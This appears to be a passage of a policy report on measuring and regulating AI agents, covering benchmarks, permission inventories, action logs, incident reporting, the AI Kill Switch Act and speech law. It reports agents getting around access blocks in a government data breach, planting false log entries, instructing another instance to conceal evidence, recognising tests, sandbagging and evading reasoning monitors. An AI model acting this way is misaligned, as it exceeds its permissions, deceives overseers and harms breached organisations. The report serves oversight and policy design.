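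As models approach the limit of a test, small choices by the analyst affect the result more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A correction of that size could lower a model's measured horizon from 29 hours to 23 and take it out of the law's scope.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to raise Sol's from 11.3 hours to 26. The estimated doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The figures need checking, because the author says that AI wrote practically all the code, but they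 suggest that METR's data are better for following a trend than for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legal threshold of 20 minutes at the 80% success rate, for example, would separate models of nearly equal ability.

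METR has since added harder tests. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results for public models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tests include much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This offers a security agency only limited reassurance, because hacking resembles the work that models do well, in that an agent can usually check whether it has broken in.

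Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the report, the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would pass a threshold set at twice the current best length in less than four months, and task length would grow about a hundredfold during two years of legislative debate. Congress could let an agency set the threshold, but the agency would need better tests for long tasks than anyone has today.

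AISI has also struggled to keep its tests hard enough for the models. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI stressed that the results show only the models' minimum capabilities. Once a model succeeds in every run, its success rate can't show how much harder the network could be before the model would fail to enter it.

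### Permission inventories

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by listing what a system can reach. For each tool and credential, the list would record what the agent can read or change, who granted the access, when it expires and whether someone could undo what the agent does with it. For example, the billing agent's release credential lets it replace the code of the live invoice service. The head of engineering issued the credential, and it never expires. The company could restore the old code in ten minutes but could not undo the leak of an invoice.

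An administrator can check an inventory of an agent's possible actions without running the model. She logs in with the agent's credentials on a copy of the system and tries each action, including those the inventory lists as unavailable. If the account can open a payroll database that is listed as unavailable, the inventory is wrong, even if nobody meant to give the agent that access.

Indirect access takes more work to find. For example, the billing agent could reach the supplier's server with an old password in the code. An auditor has to list every system that each password opens, search those systems for more passwords, and repeat until nothing new appears. This might take an afternoon for the billing company, but an auditor may never complete the list for a ministry with forty years of accumulated software.

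Even a complete list contains only known routes. An inventory for OpenAI's ExploitGym agents, for example, would have shown no internet access. The auditor therefore also needs to test the model's capabilities. If the model has found previously unknown flaws in software similar to the sandbox's, she should assume that it may escape the sandbox and reach other networks.

Researchers have many metrics for how agents use tools, but these mostly measure skill. Lassiter and Bent have compiled metrics for five properties of agents: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. One of these metrics, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent one point for the best use of a tool, and subtracts one point for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. The tester then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use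 a tool. An agent with eight good choices, one misuse and one overlooked tool scores 0.65. The score is the same whether the misuse was a bad search or the deletion of a customer table.

Precision, another measure in the compendium, would be more useful to a regulator. It is the share of an agent's tool calls that were correct for the task. Suppose a repair needs four calls, and the agent makes them correctly but also logs in to the supplier's server with the old password. It has completed the task, but its precision is 80%. A regulator could count unnecessary calls like this one and give more weight to those that could do more damage.

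### Logs, interventions and approvals

An inventory shows only what access a company has granted. To see how the company uses that access, an inspector needs a log of each tool call, with the time, the result and the name of anyone who approved it. She could then calculate how long the agent worked between human interventions and what share of its requests people approved.

Time between interventions and approval rate can both mislead. The engineer who clicked yes 300 times in half an hour intervened every six seconds, so by the first measure her agent would rank among the most closely supervised. Her 100% approval rate is a warning sign, but a careful reviewer of a very reliable agent might also approve everything. The log should therefore include how long she had each request open and whether she looked at the file it would change. The inspector could also insert a fake request to delete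 a dummy table and see whether she refuses it.

The average time between human checks can hide the riskiest periods. Suppose an engineer checks on an agent 48 times during an eight-hour day and then leaves it running for 16 hours. The average gap is about half an hour, but the longest is 16 hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 5,760 actions in that time, so an inspector should count unattended actions as well as hours.

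The log also needs protection from the agent, so the official copy should be kept on a separate server that the agent can't reach. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face planted false entries in their transcripts. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported during the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

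Some developers have published data on their own use of agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR's benchmark and concludes that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests. The length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections of METR's chart implied. This gap is plausible because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while real work often has neither. But employees choose which tasks to give agents, and most are not trying to break into computer systems. The data therefore show what agents usually accomplish in an office, which may be much less than a determined attacker could accomplish with them.

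Employees' estimates are weaker evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, which ran from August to October. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be between 1.3 and three times. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. That statement is more relevant to autonomy than the speed estimates, but a regulator would want to check it against logs.

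### How much help an agent needs

Usage records come too late to help a regulator decide whether an agent should go into service. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy in advance with an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts tasks while a user stands by to help. The testers start with no help and increase the user's involvement each round until the agent reaches a required success rate. They first let the user approve or refuse actions, then let the user give advice. The agent's level of autonomy is determined by the least involvement it needs to pass. This could take five rounds, though testers can save time by starting at the level they expect.

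Suppose the billing agent gets 20 repairs to make. It completes 12 alone, 16 when the engineer can approve or refuse its actions, and 19 when she also gives advice. The agent is rated level 5, the highest, if the pass mark is 60%, level 4 if it is 80%, and level 3 if it is 95%. The rating, like a time horizon, depends on a success rate that someone has to choose.

The test also has a weakness as a basis for a safety law. An incompetent agent is rated as having low autonomy because it needs a lot of help to succeed, but it may be able to delete a company's customer records without any help. A regulator could adapt the method by measuring the least human involvement needed to prevent serious harm.

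### Models that recognise a test

A test is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and that is becoming harder to assume. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

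A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately perform worse to appear less capable (sandbagging). Suppose a model goes beyond its assigned task in one of every 100 real jobs, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see about one incident in 1,000 tests, compared with about ten in 1,000 real jobs.

This makes better test results hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may be safer or may have learned to evade detection. METR says a conventional evaluation before release can't determine which, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Permission inventories are less vulnerable to this problem, because a password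 gives access to a database whether or not the model suspects it is being tested.

### A classified benchmark

A classified benchmark, like the one under Executive Order 14409, makes it harder for developers to train for the test. It also lets officials include knowledge of weapons and hacking that they could never publish. But a model may still recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions.

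The main drawback of a classified benchmark is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so people such as ErnestScribbler can redo the calculations. In a classified benchmark, a statistical mistake like the one METR corrected in March 2026 could go uncorrected for years, and a developer whose model fell on the wrong side of the threshold might never learn why.

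Officials could keep the tasks secret but publish the required success rate, how they treat cheating, and the margin of error. GPT-5.6 Sol's legal status could have depended on these choices, and publishing them would do little to help attackers.

Classified testing also needs staff and equipment. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, says government evaluators would need clearances and arrangements for sharing data between agencies. These do not yet exist in usable form.

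### Who writes the tests

Khan's central criticism of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law on frontier AI is that it relies on measurements nobody has agreed on. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measure, and even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. METR and AISI do have methods, but these aren't agreed standards. The three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol support Khan's criticism, since METR had a detailed procedure and still couldn't settle on a reliable number.

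OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the missing methods with the companies it would evaluate. Khan objects that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law with benchmarks written by industry would in effect let the industry regulate itself. Khan accepts that the evaluators need the companies' expertise, but wants the methods to be published and independently validated, with the public body having final authorship. Since there are only about five frontier developers, the commentary suggests that the government could assess them itself instead of building a private assessment industry.

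Either approach requires evaluators who are hard to find. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports METR's concern that the number of people able to evaluate frontier systems independently isn't growing quickly enough. A single time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, which could use up half of the 30 days that developers may give the government under the executive order before anyone tests for other dangers.

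Independent evaluators also depend on the companies for evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Infobae reports that in the later review of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, because it could help other developers move faster. A regulator with legal powers could demand the full data. But a developer that publishes its model's weights would have less data to provide because, as Khan points out, it can't observe incidents on other people's computers.

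### The measures compared

If a law presumes that a system with dangerous access is autonomous, the permission inventory is the best starting point, because an inspector can check it before the agent starts work and at any time afterward. The inspector can then use logs to check whether a person really made the important decisions. Capability tests are most useful for judging whether the model could get around the limits in the inventory, which requires less precision than deciding whether its time horizon is 23 hours or 25.

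| Measure | What it captures | Who holds the data | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The difficulty of well-defined tasks that a model can complete alone | The evaluator, with access from the developer | Use a weak scaffold or a favourable rule on cheating; the model may also underperform on purpose |
| Cyber range | Whether an agent can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | The testing body | Submit a version with stronger safeguards than attackers would face |
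| Classified benchmark | Dangerous abilities, including some that officials can't discuss | The government | The model may recognise the test and underperform |
| Assisted evaluation | The least human help an agent needs to succeed | The certifying body | Choose a high pass mark, so that the agent needs more help and gets a lower level |
| Permission inventory | What a system can read and change | The organisation running the system | Leave out indirect access, or add access after the inspection |
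| Tool-call precision | The share of an agent's actions that were correct for the task | The evaluator or the organisation running the system | Define the task so broadly that almost any action counts as necessary |
| Action log | What the system did | The organisation running the system, and sometimes its supplier | Leave some tools out of the log, or let the agent edit it |
| Time between interventions | How long the system works without a person | The organisation running the system | Add meaningless clicks |
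| Approval rate and viewing time | Whether reviewers seem to exercise judgement | The organisation running the system | Refuse a few harmless requests and leave others open on the screen |

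## Whether a separate set of rules could be enforced

Even if Congress adopted a permissions test and let inspectors check inventories and logs, the rules would fail if the companies they bound couldn't see what an agent was doing. That could happen when a customer turns a query service into an agent, or when someone downloads a model and runs it privately. The rules could also fail if an agent did harm before its developer had released anything, because duties that start at release would not yet apply.

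### A query service in a loop

If a law relied on the developer's label for a model, a customer who runs the model's text answers as commands on a live server all night would count as using a query service, and nobody would have to follow the rules for autonomous systems in that case.

The developer can see part of what a customer's system does, because the customer's script sends back the result of each command. The developer also has the account name and the time of each request. If one account sends 3,000 requests between midnight and six, or about one every seven seconds, nobody is typing them by hand, but a company that has the model summarise 3,000 invoices produces much the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the developer has to read the text or have software read it, which some business customers won't accept.

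Even then, the developer can't see what the server controls. A command that restarts a program looks the same on a test machine as at a waterworks. The developer may also know little about the customer. Anthropic responded to the June export controls with a worldwide shutdown because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

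The customer, by contrast, wrote the script, holds the server's credentials and can keep a log. Duties that depend on permissions should therefore fall on whoever connects the model to live systems. Greg Sadler, lead author of an Australian study of gaps in AI law, says in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that regulation "has to match the risk to the person who can best manage it". He was arguing for duties on developers, and compared holding businesses responsible for a model's hidden faults to making drivers install their own airbags. His principle also supports holding customers responsible for the access they grant.

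Developers would still have to assess how their models behave when run in a loop, as the FRONTIER Act would probably require. A law could also require developers to ask customers to declare their agents, and to suspend accounts that appear to be used for attacks. A dishonest customer won't declare their agents, and could divide an attack among several developers' models so that each developer sees only part of it. Developers' monitoring would catch only some of these customers.

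### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the developer's service. If someone then turned the model into an agent and used it to attack a government, several parties could still have duties, but most of them would see very little of what the agent did.

| Party | What it can observe | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
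| Developer that publishes the weights | Its own tests before publication, and almost nothing afterwards | Test the model as an agent, and withhold the weights if the results are bad enough |
| Website that hosts the files | Accounts and downloads | Keep records and remove a model when ordered |
| Company that rents out computers | Who pays, how much computing they use and where their network traffic goes | Identify customers and cut off those who attack others |
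| Author of a free scaffold | Usually nothing after the download | Include safe default settings, which a user can remove |
| Person running the agent | Everything the agent does, if they keep a log | Follow the same rules as any other operator |
| Target of an attack | The break-in, though not always that an agent carried it out | Report the attack and repair the flaw |

Only the developer can stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading, and only before publishing it. A later order could remove the files from a website but not from the computers of people who had already copied them. The decisive rule for these models therefore has to apply at publication and depend on capability, because nobody knows at that point what permissions users will grant the model. A US rule would have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes weights abroad, although it could bind American hosting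 sites and companies that rent out computing power.

Governments can also protect the systems that agents might attack, which helps no matter who runs the agent. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools can include covered frontier models where appropriate.

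### Incidents before release

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows why a rule that applies only once a model is released can come too late. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that it happened on 18 June 2026, while OpenAI was using an experimental model for internal training and evaluation without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent had been assigned to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It got around access blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

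Someone might ask a search chatbot the same research question, so an inspector who saw only the task and a list of intended permissions could easily have placed this agent in a low tier.

The attack on Hugging Face also came out of an internal evaluation, and the consultancy Sibenco notes that Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations' systems during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. Some of the models in these incidents were already available to customers, so a law that applies only once a model is released might have covered them. But it would have missed the experimental model in the Medicare breach, and duties written for customers' use might not have covered the tests.

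The developer is the obvious party to regulate because it has the model, the scaffold and the transcripts, but it also has to examine them. OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, during a check for misaligned model activity, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC. OpenAI emailed a public government mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The agency that runs the portal took another five days to tell the national cyber security centre.

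A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened only part of that delay. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that rarely reads its transcripts will have little to report. If it runs from the event, a company can break the law before it knows anything has happened. A better rule would start the deadline at discovery but also require developers to review, within, say, a week, the logs of any agent that could reach the internet.

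### Australia's response

The Australian government dropped its proposal for mandatory AI guardrails and chose to rely on existing privacy, consumer and workplace laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the decision to look for specific gaps before writing new law. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared relying on existing laws to regulating drones with road rules, because agents carry out tasks as well as generating text.

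The government changed course in July 2026, when it said it would legislate national AI standards. On 10 November, after the Medicare breach, it accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies. They ask officials to do the following, among other things:

- consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents;
- explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
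- examine criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model;
- strengthen agencies' defences, train their staff and leave fewer government systems reachable from the internet;
- work out what the country's AI Safety Institute needs for research and evaluation;
- check by the end of 2026 whether national crisis plans take account of AI.

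None of this creates a duty yet. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the full review remains unpublished and that Albanese suggested this was for national-security reasons.

The government also announced a new regulator for "frontier AI" companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says those companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, give independent evaluators access, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The government has not decided whether compute, capability, revenue or something else will determine which companies are covered.

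Australia's plans address autonomy through the incidents that companies must report, while company-wide duties apply only to companies at the frontier. This division is sensible because officials can recognise that an agent has broken into a server without first deciding how autonomous it was. They would still have to define "misaligned behaviour" narrowly enough to exclude trivial cases.

The "failure to prevent" offence would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a particular break-in. Australian police said they had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and had not opened a criminal investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no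 law.

Australia's main difficulty will be that OpenAI trains its models elsewhere. The proposed duties would cover companies that want to operate in Australia, so the government's leverage is access to its market. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", and that companies training abroad might meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. A company with no Australian business would have little reason to cooperate, even though its agents could still reach Australian websites. The government plans to bring its standards to parliament in 2027.

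### Incident reports

A reporting rule needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and an office that reads the reports promptly. It also has to give companies a reason to report embarrassing facts. Most of the discussion in Washington has been about that incentive.

President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents when it met on 12 November 2026, and its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that nobody announced a decision or a timetable, and that the official statement left unclear whether reporting would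 be voluntary.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. They hoped this would encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers that they had to report and fix such incidents or face unspecified consequences.

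Limiting liability for those who report incidents makes sense for a bank that an agent has attacked. It is harder to justify for the company whose agent attacked the bank, particularly if the bank wants compensation. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed this year's incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The Australian committee's compromise is better than a general limit on liability. Under it, regulators could not use the reported information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found.

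AI companies may not strongly oppose a reporting duty. According to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so.

Victims of cyberattacks also need legal protection. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping rules, and businesses rely on it when they exchange information about threats. In November the act was a month from expiring. If it lapsed, companies might hesitate to share the network records that show where an attack came from.

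### Logs and human approval

The reliability of a report depends on the records behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, suggests that organisations using agents consider live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. This is only guidance, and to make it enforceable, a law would have to specify how long companies keep the logs, who may inspect them and what happens if they are missing.

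A regulator with a right to inspect logs also needs people qualified to read them. Without such staff, it could do little more than check that the logs exist. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the government's plans, "Where are those people in the plan?" The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much text to read that they left most of it to AI agents.

A requirement for human approval works best when a tool enforces it. If the billing company's release tool rejected any release without a named person's signature, an inspector could test the requirement in minutes by submitting an unsigned release.

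Requiring human approval for certain actions would be impractical for a developer training agents in bulk. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 agents, each of which attempts one action an hour that needs approval, and a careful review takes two minutes. It would need about 333 people reviewing at all times. The developer would do better to block those actions during training and watch for agents that try to get around the block. Approval is more useful once agents do real work for customers, because a reviewer may then have a good reason to approve an action.

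### The AI Kill Switch Act

If monitoring and approval fail, a government may want to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to report incidents and be technically able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists events that could trigger an order:

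- an AI tries to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order;
- its conduct leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- people lose control of it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue an order, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce. CISA, part of the same department, would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Roll Call reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company just above the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so even the lower fine could exceed that.

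Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no current law guarantees that the leading developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes control. That is a good reason to require and test a shutdown capability, even if nobody ever orders a shutdown.

An order would work well against an agent that depends on the developer's service, because the customer's script has no further commands to run once the developer stops answering. But unless the developer can identify the agent's account, it would have to cut off every harmless customer too. The bill should help by letting the Secretary limit a model instead of shutting it down.

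An order could not reach copies of a model people had already downloaded. Extending the kill-switch duty to those copies would make it nearly impossible for large American companies to publish powerful models, but exempting the copies would leave them outside the law. The sponsors or CISA would have to decide whether the duty covers them, which matters far more than the size of the fines.

For incidents in testing, the main problem is acting quickly enough. Even a Secretary with full powers could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents until the company traced the Hugging Face attack to them. The trigger for concealed capabilities has a similar weakness, since officials would have no reason to act if a model hid its capabilities successfully.

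Other countries worry that Washington could shut off American models they rely on. Politico notes a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, after the White House abruptly restricted new models. A foreign hospital that depends on an American model would have reason to fear losing it without ever learning why.

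### Legal power in the United States

US officials have few ways to impose separate rules on private companies without Congress. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't use that section to impose such a requirement, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

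The clause also concerns models, not the operation of agents, so a rule requiring a person to approve an agent's changes to a power station's controls would not contradict it. But the order does not authorize such a rule, and a president generally needs a statute to impose one on private companies.

The government has more power over its own networks. Section 2 of the order calls for binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies. CISA could probably use these directives to make agencies keep an inventory of their agents, restrict the agents' credentials and require approval for dangerous actions. Officials could then see how well separate rules work before Congress extends them to anyone else.

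The administration has relied mainly on persuasion with companies. In September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. Shorouk News reports that the accord supports independent auditors, safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and action against unintended behaviour by models. It is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". At the November meeting, Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, said that more companies might join and that he was working with the signatories on common standards.

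The accord might gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would risk such action. The risk would be lower for a company that made no such claims or never signed.

States can pass their own laws, but the administration has tried to discourage them from doing so. *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws* (Edwards, 2026) describes an order that directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband funds from states whose laws conflict with national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would still have to persuade judges or Congress to override it.

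### Whether a model's answers are protected speech

A developer could also challenge a new law under the First Amendment, which restricts the US government's power to regulate speech. Such a challenge is stronger for query services, because their product is text.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that although AI models have no rights, the Constitution generally protects what they write, largely because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech. By this reasoning, banning a chatbot from explaining a virus would raise many of the same problems as banning a book about the virus.

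Peter Salib took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that a model's output is not its developer's speech because the developer neither chooses the particular answer nor intends to communicate it. The question came up in court after the mother of a teenager who had killed himself sued Character.AI. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbots was speech, but she left room for the company to raise the argument again.

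Volokh and his co-authors are more persuasive about ordinary answers, because a reader's interest in an explanation doesn't depend on who wrote it. Salib's argument is stronger against a developer that claims every output as its own opinion.

Rules on actions are easier to defend. Breaking into someone else's server is illegal even though it can be done by typing text. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. A rule that an agent needs a person's approval before it releases software or uses a password similarly targets what the agent does.

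But if a campaign group uses an agent to post comments and write to officials, requiring approval for every message would burden the group's speech. A careful statute would therefore require approval for listed acts, such as payments and software releases, but not for ordinary messages.

Governments also have some power to restrict dangerous answers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even when the help consisted of speech about lawful activities. That ban covered help to particular groups, so the ruling would not automatically justify restricting what a chatbot tells the general public. The reasoning in *Corley* might also let the government restrict working attack code more easily than an explanation of how attacks work.

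Congress has a practical reason to put rules on AI agents' actions and rules on models' answers in separate provisions. If a court struck down the rules on answers, the rules on actions could survive.

### Congress after the midterms

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they would need two-thirds majorities to override a presidential veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. It cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

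Some of the proposals would go much further than rules for agents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. These abilities are close to autonomy, but an AI can have them regardless of the permissions its owner has granted.

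Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. It would also make it a crime for AI company employees to disable technical safeguards. That clause would need an exception for testing, since evaluators sometimes turn safeguards off to find out what a model could do for an attacker.

Narrower measures seem more likely to pass, and incident reporting has the best chance. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both include it and have sponsors from both parties. Moran introduced a separate reporting bill in June, and the task force is working on its own standards. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents. Congress could agree on that requirement without first settling on a general definition of an agent.

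Lieu plans to push his shutdown bill in the new Congress. He may find agreement harder to reach on it, because it would let one official turn off a product that millions of people use.
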